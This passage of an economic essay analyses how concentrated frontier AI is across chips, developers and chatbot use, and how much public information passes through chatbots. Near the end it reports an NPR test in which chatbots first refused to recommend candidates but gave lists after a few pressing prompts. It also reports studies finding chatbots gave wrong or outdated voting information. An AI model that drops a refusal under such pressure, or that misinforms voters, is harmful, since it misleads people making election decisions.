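Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by only 11%, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error about 12% higher. A leader gets little extra accuracy for each additional billion dollars, which makes it hard to get far ahead by spending. But prediction error is a poor measure of usefulness, which weakens this argument. A 12% difference might go unnoticed when a model writes a recipe but determine whether it can complete a week-long programming task.

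Better methods also make any given level of capability cheaper to reach over time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training to a fixed level halves every eight months. They compare this to 19th-century railways. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast, a competitor could have built a parallel line within a few years for a fraction of the original price, and the first railway's monopoly wouldn't have lasted.

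The analogy works over several years but not over six months, which is the delay they emphasise. The cost halves every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $595 million after six months, $354 million after a year and $125 million after two. It would take about 27 months to fall to a tenth. So if followers match a leader within six months at a small fraction of the cost, they must be saving money in some other way.

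### What DeepSeek V3's $5 million leaves out

The usual example of a cheap follower is DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024. It was far better than the original GPT-4, and Goldstein and Salib contrast its training cost of just over $5 million with more than $100 million for GPT-4. At the rate in the railway example, better methods alone would have reduced $100 million to about $16 million in the 21 months between the two releases.

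DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of training V3 at $5.58 million, based on 2.788 million Nvidia H800 GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 10% to 23% of research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, the research compute behind V3 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

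Goldstein and Salib answer that the comparison is fair because OpenAI's published training costs have the same omission. They add that anybody can now build a model of V3's quality for about $5 million, since the research has been done. Both replies seem right, and the second may understate the case, because V3's weights are public and nobody needs to train it again. But a company that wants to stay within six months of the frontier needs a new model every few months, and it must do the research for each one or get it from somebody else.

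V3 may also have been further behind than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. By the measure in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it only matched Claude 3 Opus, a model almost ten months older, and that was the widest gap on record. On the tests in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, it scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier. A company seven to ten months behind can sell to many customers, but the leader has most of a year to charge the rest a high price.

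### Learning from a leader's answers

Most followers have much less compute than the companies they follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Clever methods can make up for a gap that large only if they help the poorer company more than the richer one. New algorithms generally don't, because the leaders also have excellent researchers, and more chips for testing ideas. Copying the leaders' published methods helps, and other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their work.

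Distillation favours the follower. A developer sends many questions to a leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can then imitate good solutions that it might otherwise have needed much trial and error to find. This doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and according to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of distilling from Claude.

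Distillation has limits, especially for small models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models can also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks. Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation might reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

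A rough calculation turns this into months. The compute in leading models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to Korinek and Vipra. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, they multiply the value of each unit of compute by about 2.8 a year. Effective compute then grows about 11.6-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be

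12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(11.6) ≈ 11 months

behind. If distillation cut the disadvantage from tenfold to about threefold, the delay would be about six months. The inputs are uncertain, and the follower has to learn new methods as soon as the leader does. But the result explains how a company with a small budget can be a short time behind. Capabilities are advancing so quickly that even a large difference in spending amounts to less than a year.

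To keep its position in this calculation, the follower also has to increase its compute 4.1-fold a year. A tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2025 was already $800 million. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a third of that in the years for which they published figures. More companies can afford such sums than can afford to train at the frontier, but hardly any universities or newspapers can.

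Some followers may depend on distillation less than their rivals believe. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third on one general index despite being built with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic had. If so, Moonshot saved resources mainly in other ways, and the leaders can't stop it from following simply by guarding their models' answers.

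### How far behind the followers are

Followers that publish their weights are the easiest to measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

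Each of these lags grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag also depends on the test used. In October, when the model first became available, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported a score on a different index that put it ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much to use.

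The followers are further behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between a GPT model from March (157) and its successor from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar range for slightly older models, four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

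Public tests probably understate how far followers are behind, since a developer can train with a known test in mind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight benchmarks with private questions and nine with public ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The three-month estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be too low, although the comparison covers earlier models and may not apply to it.

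These figures don't suggest that the leaders are moving out of their competitors' reach. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general abilities at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks.

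The supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies' willingness to give them away. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was backing away from them, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba was also leaning towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. A follower that keeps its weights private adds a producer to the market, but nobody else can operate its model.

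### If leaders keep their best models

All of these lags compare open models with closed models that the public can use, and Raschka warns that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. They have certainly gone further in private since. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Employees are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. Their stated reason is safety, but the decision would also affect competition.

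A follower's distance from the frontier is its lag behind the public models plus the public models' lag behind the private ones. If the best unreleased model were, hypothetically, six months ahead of anything on sale, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be three months behind the best public model and nine months behind the private one. The follower also could not train on the private model's answers. In the rough calculation above, losing the benefit of distillation altogether would lengthen the delay from six months to eleven.

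Followers could still distil from the models that leaders do sell, hire people who had worked on the private ones, and learn from announcements that a capability is possible. Epoch AI compares this last advantage to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had shown it was possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

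The more serious threat to followers is that leaders may use private models to do research. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best internal model builds the next one faster, extending its lead. Even if the gap in compute stayed at tenfold, followers would then no longer stay a fixed number of months behind. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains from using models this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A leader that stopped selling its best model would also have more chips free for such research, but less revenue to pay for them.

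Withholding the newest models would affect the market for answers differently from the race in research. The public couldn't use the withheld models, so it would choose between the leaders' older models and the followers' newer ones, which would become more alike the longer the leaders held back. The exception is an arrangement Mills describes, in which companies let outsiders use the withheld models only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. In those fields, a leader could sell answers that no follower could match.

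## How concentrated chips, developers and chatbot use are

Concentration should be measured separately for chips, developers and chatbot use, because the leading companies differ. OpenAI runs the most popular chatbot but owns very few chips, while Oracle owns a great many chips and mostly rents them out. A market can also support several frontier developers while one of them has nearly all the customers.

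### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring market shares gives large firms disproportionate weight, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add 250 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

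The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* treats a market that scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667. The threshold comes from the merger guidelines that American agencies released in December 2023, which the Chambers legal guide *Merger Control 2026* still describes as current. The agencies use the score to judge mergers, and a high score isn't in itself an offence. They presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves a market above 1,800 and raises the index by more than 100.

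### Who owns the chips

Five American companies, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI chips: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from TPUs, chips Google designs itself. Chinese companies together had just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

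These figures are enough to estimate a range for the index. Google's one-quarter share adds 625 points. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million, which adds about 130. The other three hyperscalers together hold about 35%, and none is bigger than Google, so they add between 400 and 715, depending on how evenly they split that share. The largest of the remaining owners is probably CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, with about 4%, so the remaining owners together can't add much more than 125. The total is therefore between about 1,150 and 1,600, which is below the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

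Chip design is much more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the world total, which alone would put the index above 4,000.

Estimates of who owns the chips are rough because few companies disclose what they buy. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue and divides it among buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. In a newsletter on the same data, Epoch AI put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from around 60%. The upward trend is therefore better established than the exact share.

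This estimate of China's share is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled chips and the American chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The world total already includes those smuggled chips under other owners, so reassigning them would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. The hyperscalers' share wouldn't fall, because Epoch AI assumes the smuggled chips came through server makers and smaller cloud companies.

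### How much the leading developers use

Owning chips is different from using them to build frontier models. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of five leading developers' capacity for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, formerly called xAI, is the AI business of SpaceX.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
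| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The 16 million in the last column is the capacity that was probably in operation at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold. With a six-month delay, about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers would have had 51% of that capacity. With no delay, they would have had 31%.

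The figures for individual developers are also uncertain. Anthropic's figure is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its chief competitor, told investors how much power Anthropic's data centres drew. Google DeepMind's figure depends on how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and other products, which outsiders can only guess.

The five developers' share of the capacity devoted to language models must be higher than their 38% share of all capacity, though by an amount nobody has estimated well. Much of the remaining capacity isn't held by rival chatbot makers. Some of it is used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, or run models for biology or robotics. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models use part of the rest.

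The five are fairly evenly matched. If they were the whole market, the index would be about 2,220, compared with 2,000 for five equal firms. OpenAI has the highest median estimate, but its range overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's.

This balance may not last. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing capacity in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's capacity between them and both kept up that pace, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls the calculation naïve. Much of the world's capacity is already committed under long contracts, and the two companies would have to keep finding the money. But rapid revenue growth had already let them outbid others, and they were the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in the price of renting chips in early 2026.

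### Renting and owning

OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. A developer that rents chips depends on whether the owner will renew the contract and at what price. Some owners are also competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while selling Gemini, which competes with Claude, and Google DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents out.

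An owner instead depends on a supply of chips, which for most companies still means Nvidia, and bears the loss if the chips stand idle. SpaceX reduced that risk in 2026 by renting its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of what SpaceX's AI business was using at the end of 2025. The deal moved this capacity from one frontier developer to another without changing the ownership figures.

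The cloud companies rent computing power to AI developers and also sell the developers' models. A business can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Anthropic shares the revenue with them. Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue. Until April 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI a fifth of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Those payments ended after the two companies renegotiated.

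This dependence gives the hyperscalers influence over which developers can grow and how much profit they keep, but not, by itself, over what a chatbot tells its users. A hyperscaler that wanted to change a chatbot's answers would have to use its bargaining power over the developer, which can resist more easily if it has several cloud providers.

### Chatbot use since mid-2025

The best public data on chatbot use come from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. According to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD.AI team, Similarweb combines browsing records from a panel of millions of internet users, data that websites share, and public information. Its estimates are least reliable for small countries.

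The marketing agency Momentic uses these data to calculate shares for seven assistants. The table is based on the squares of the May 2025 and October 2026 shares in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

| Assistant | Share, May 2025 | Squared | Share, October 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 79.0% | 6,241 | 56.6% | 3,204 |
| Gemini (Google) | 7.6% | 58 | 24.7% | 610 |
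| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2 | 11.7% | 137 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 40 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 2.6% | 7 | 1.9% | 4 |
| Perplexity | 1.8% | 3 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.3% | 2 | 0.7% | 0 |
| HHI | | about 6,350 | | about 3,970 |

The index fell by more than a third between May 2025 and October 2026 but is still over twice the threshold of 1,800. The market went from being as concentrated as one with 1.6 equal-sized firms to being as concentrated as one with 2.5. ChatGPT accounts for most of the index in both months.

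Similarweb publishes its own shares, which should not be mixed with Momentic's because Similarweb's total includes a small "Other" category, while Momentic's covers only visits to its seven assistants. In May 2026, ChatGPT had 52.7% by Similarweb's count and 53.7% by Momentic's. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives rounded shares for the leaders, and the trade site PPC Land reported the full set. On Similarweb's figures, the index fell from about 5,960 in June 2025 to about 3,630 in May 2026. The fall is about the same size in both series, though the levels differ slightly.

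The index had stopped falling by the spring of 2026. By Momentic's figures, it was about 3,840 in April and then rose slowly as ChatGPT regained some of its share. ChatGPT's share had shrunk earlier because visits to Gemini more than doubled and visits to Claude rose sixfold. Visits to ChatGPT's own website barely changed, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later.

A smaller share for ChatGPT means that more people have a second source of information, or at least visit one. But OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with the 900 million that Demsas cited in May, so a change to ChatGPT's answers would have reached more people than before.

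National figures matter more than world figures if the concern is one country's public. In September 2026, ChatGPT had 68.2% of visits in the United Kingdom, for an index of about 5,030. The index was lower in Russia, at about 3,160, because DeepSeek had almost a third of the visits. In Italy, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT. The figures for China mean very little, because the seven assistants don't include Doubao and other Chinese products that are more popular there.

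### Apps, business use and built-in assistants

Web visit counts exclude phone apps. In the United States in May 2026, apps accounted for 38% of ChatGPT's users, 31% of Gemini's and 60% of Perplexity's (people who used both the app and the website are counted twice). On the same basis, adding apps raises the index for American users from about 3,400 to 3,620. This makes the market look slightly more concentrated, largely because ChatGPT's app is so popular.

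App data are even less settled than web data. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Grok had reached 15.2% of the app market, while Similarweb's American figures for May imply about 4%. The dates and methods differ, but a fourfold gap is a good reason not to rely on any single count.

Business use is also missing. Rijo (2026) notes in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* that about 45% of Anthropic's revenue comes from its API, the service other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Much of that work is probably programming, which has little to do with what the public believes. But when a company uses a model in its customer service or news app, the model's developer reaches people who never visit the developer's own website.

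The largest omission is probably assistants inside products that people already use. Meta AI has no separate website in these figures because most people use it in Meta's own apps. Most use of Copilot happens inside Windows, Microsoft's browser and its office software. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appear on more than 43% of American searches, but those searches don't count as visits to Gemini. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) covers a report that estimated AI use at 76 billion sessions a month, about seven times the 10.7 billion web visits used to calculate Momentic's shares. The two counts probably cover different products.

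Counting assistants outside the seven could in principle bring the index below 1,800. If many small companies shared the missing visits, those visits would have to make up about a third of the new total. If one company had them all, its share would add over 1,000 points and the index would stay well above 1,800.

The index also treats each visit as a sale to one firm, although people often use several assistants. The OECD.AI team found that people who use a smaller chatbot almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well. The three leaders can therefore reach all but a few users, but many users could notice if one assistant's answers began to differ from another's.

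### Gemini's rise and Google's existing products

Gemini's share of visits rose from 7.6% in May 2025 to a peak of 28.6% in June 2026. This might show that a good product can still win users from a dominant one, or that Google can send people to its chatbot from products they already use. Similarweb favours the second explanation, describing Gemini as "riding distribution it already owns" in Search, Android and Google's office software, Workspace.

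Some evidence suggests that people are readier to accept AI in a tool they already have open than to switch to a new one. Momentic notes that part of Gemini's web traffic arrives from other Google pages, so its share can change when Google moves a link. Similarweb found that use of AI Overviews kept growing, while use of AI Mode, a chat-like version of search that people have to select, levelled off and then declined a little.

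Yet Gemini's share began to fall in the summer of 2026, even though Google still had its distribution, and dropped for four months in a row to 24.7%. On American phones, where Google controls the Android system, Gemini's app grew more slowly over the year to May 2026 than the apps of ChatGPT's other challengers. Gemini had started from a larger base than most of them, which makes fast growth harder, but preinstallation evidently wasn't enough to keep it ahead.

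Copilot is a stronger counterexample. Microsoft can put it in front of nearly everybody who uses Windows, but Copilot's share of web visits stayed around 2% for the year to May 2026, according to Similarweb. Its American visits roughly doubled in the spring, but about two-thirds of visitors left after a single page. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was probably sending them there. Distribution can evidently bring people to a chatbot's site without getting them to use it, although web data can't show how many people use Copilot only inside Windows.

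Claude's growth shows that a company can also gain users without an existing platform. Anthropic has no search engine or phone operating system, and Rijo reports that 73.6% of visits to Claude's website were direct and only 0.46% came from paid advertising. But the OECD.AI team found that Claude's users were more likely than ChatGPT's or Gemini's to visit sites for programmers and professionals, so its growth may not be a good guide to how the general public chooses an assistant.

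Gemini also improved during the same months, so traffic data can't separate the effect of its quality from the effect of Google's links. A test would require Google to promote Gemini in some countries and not in others, or a regulator to make Google offer a choice of assistants. Most likely, distribution helped Gemini grow quickly once the product was good enough, but couldn't keep every user it brought in.

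Any part of Gemini's share that comes from Google's distribution is not explained by the cost of training. Google's reach also means that the lower index for chatbots may overstate how far power has spread. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google. When someone who uses both asks Gemini a question instead of ChatGPT, the chatbot market becomes less concentrated, but the answer comes from the company that already runs their search engine.

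## How much of what people learn passes through AI models

ChatGPT received about 57% of visits to the leading chatbots in October 2026. That figure excludes everything people learned from television, newspapers, search pages and neighbours. A company could have the whole chatbot market and still supply very little of the public's information. Testing whether people rely on AI models for information requires a measure that covers all of their sources.

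### Attention share

Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, designed such a measure for older media. In *Media Power* (2015), Prat noted that American radio, television stations and daily newspapers had Herfindahl-Hirschman scores of only 545, 253 and 191, while a well-known critic complained that five companies dominated the industry. Prat thought the scores missed the problem because they treat each medium as a separate market, whereas elections depend on how many independent sources each voter has across all media.

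He therefore starts with individuals. If somebody follows four news sources, each has a quarter of that person's attention. A source's attention share is its average over all N voters, with zero for those who never use it:

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) ÷ N

Prat's later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, gives the example of a country with 20 million people and two television channels, each with 10 million viewers. The first channel's viewers use no other source of news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources besides the channel. The channels have identical ratings, but the first has 50% of the country's attention and the second has 18.75%.

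An attention share can be converted into votes under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose a fraction a of voters act on reports from one owner who always backs the same candidate, while everybody else sees unbiased news and prefers the opponent by a margin m. The owner's candidate wins if

a + (1 − a)(1 − m)/2 > 1/2, which simplifies to m < a/(1 − a)

An owner with 10% of attention could overturn a margin of about 11 percentage points. The simplest version of Prat's media power index is proportional to the same expression. Using 2012 data, he calculated that News Corp, then the owner of Fox, could have overturned a margin of 22 points, enough to change the result of almost any American presidential election.

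These are upper limits because they assume that voters remember a single news item, believe it, and stay with an outlet after it becomes biased. Using estimates of Fox News's actual effect on votes, which implied that 91% of voters were immune, Prat put News Corp's chance of swinging a presidential election at 9%.

### Who gets news from a chatbot

For the annual Digital News Report, the broadest survey of news use, YouGov interviewed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

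Those two figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share of attention. For 100 people who match the survey, the estimate assumes that the one whose main source is AI uses no others, and that the other nine chatbot users each have three more sources.

| People | Attention each gives to chatbots | Addition to chatbots' share |
|---|---|---|
| 90 who don't use chatbots for news | 0% | 0 |
| 9 who use a chatbot and three other sources | 25% | 2.25 points |
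| 1 who uses only a chatbot | 100% | 1 point |
| All 100 | | 3.25% |

If the leading company has 57% of this use, which is ChatGPT's share of visits, it has about 1.9% of attention to news. The assumption about the other sources is invented, but changing it doesn't affect the result much. Even if all ten users gave half their attention to chatbots, the leader's share would be 2.9%.

In Britain in 2016, Sky had about 6% of people's attention to news and News Corp had about 3%. The competition authority advised against letting Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox buy Sky unless Fox gave up Sky News, partly because the combined share would have been about 10%. In a study of 36 countries by Prat and Patrick Kennedy, which Columbia Business School summarised, every country had at least one media organisation with a share of 8% or more.

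For the leading chatbot to reach 8% as one of four sources, about 56% of people would have to use chatbots for news. The share who do rose from 7% to 10% in one year. Reaching 56% would take around 15 years if the share kept growing by three percentage points a year, or about five if it kept growing by 43% a year. One year's change in rounded percentages is too little evidence to tell which is more likely.

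Prat worried most about people with few news sources, since they have nothing to check a biased report against. He found that older people, low earners and people without a college education tended to use fewer sources. Chatbots have so far spread mostly among people unlike them. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

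Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. The Reuters Institute suggests that much of the distrust comes from people with no experience of the technology. But people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to start using them, so the gap doesn't show that use creates trust.

Attention share may understate a chatbot's influence. The most common use, which 42% of users reported, was asking a follow-up question, presumably often about a story they had found elsewhere. A third asked a chatbot whether a news source was reliable, and an answer that takes a minute to read could change how someone treats a newspaper for years. The survey also covers only news, and a person who asks ChatGPT about a vaccine may not think of the answer as news.

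People who open the original source can check the model's version of it. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These percentages cover all respondents, and only 9% of people in those markets get news from a chatbot, so the 4% amounts to about four in ten chatbot news users. The real figure is probably lower, because people forget what they clicked on and like to appear careful.

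### AI summaries in search results

The survey's 10% also leaves out people who never chose to use a chatbot but saw an AI summary above their Google results. In March 2025, 58% of a panel of 900 American adults made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, according to the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

The panel members had agreed to install software that recorded every page they visited. Pew collected 68,879 separate Google searches from that month, ran them again in April to see what the results pages contained, and compared the contents with what each person did next. About 18% of searches produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source inside the summary in only 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

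The comparison can't show how much of this difference the summaries caused. Google displayed them for 60% of searches beginning with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who type the name of a shop usually want its website, but a sentence may be enough for those asking when the clocks change. Pew also ran the searches a few weeks after people had made them, so some people may have seen a different page from the one it analysed.

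Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoid the main problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by running a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, the extension silently removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up the page. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the rest to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. It recorded up to two weeks of searches per person. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

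Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. During the same weeks, the extension hid the overview from one group of people and left it visible to another. Of the searches with an overview, 54% ended without a click to an outside website when it was hidden, and 72% when it was visible. The average number of clicks per search was 0.61 without the overview and 0.38 with it. For searches that produced no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

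A June revision, reported by PPC Land, changed the estimates only slightly. In the revised estimates, overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5%. Agarwal and Sen wrote in a later summary that links inside the overviews brought in only about 8% of all clicks.

An increase of 18 percentage points on 42% of searches raises the share of all searches that end without a click by only about 8 points. Many searches ended that way regardless, including half of those with no overview. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 produced no click to an outside site, but not all of these can be attributed to AI. The participants were paid volunteers who used Chrome on a desktop computer, and people may search differently on phones.

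Still, for people who read only the summary, Google's model determines both the facts they see and the wording. People don't seem to value the summaries much. Those who lost the overviews were as satisfied with their searches as those who kept them, and many of the participants sent to AI Mode removed the extension or found ways around it. Google's AI reaches people mainly because it appears at the top of a page they already use. When an overview appeared lower down, it had no measurable effect on clicks.

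The effect is probably weaker for news. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns AI overviews off for some news searches, especially on breaking stories, and shows links to original reporting instead. Summaries are more likely to give the background to a story than to report it.

Over time, AI summaries could increase AI's share of attention by drawing visitors away from publishers, which earn money from them. Business Insider's traffic from search fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. But Google introduced AI Overviews only in 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline in traffic, and newspapers were losing jobs long before then.

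### Questions about voting

An election is a useful test of how much people learn through AI because they have a decision to make and many of the answers are easy to check. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In late September 2026, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% said the same about deciding whom to vote for. These figures combine use with intention, so the share who used AI for these purposes before the November midterms may have been smaller.

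That is still a larger audience than the 1% who call AI their main source of news. Somebody who watches television news all year might consult a chatbot once, the night before voting, about an obscure race for state assembly, and that conversation would count for almost nothing in an average of their attention over the year.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of the answers AI products give voters. Researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven products and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on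 the wrong day or skip a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its API, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared API answers with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported worse results from an earlier study, in which nearly a third of the voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

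NPR also tested whether chatbots would recommend candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the reporters posed as liberal, independent and conservative voters in New York. All five chatbots refused at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. The lists followed the preferences each voter had stated, so they aren't evidence that the companies favour a party.

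Perhaps few people make such requests. Anthropic said that questions about who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September. This figure doesn't contradict the poll, because a person can have hundreds of conversations in a year and needs only one to choose a candidate.

These errors could make a voter miss a deadline even if nobody intended them. They are evidence that people who rely on a chatbot can end up with false beliefs, but not that its operator can choose those beliefs. The errors also differed between companies, so voters didn't all receive the same wrong answer.

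### Grounding and the search index

A model's training ends months before most people use it, so it can't have learned about last week's candidate debate. Developers deal with this through grounding, in which the model looks up current material before it answers. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds text from some of those pages to the user's question. The model then writes an answer from the combined text, with no change to its weights.

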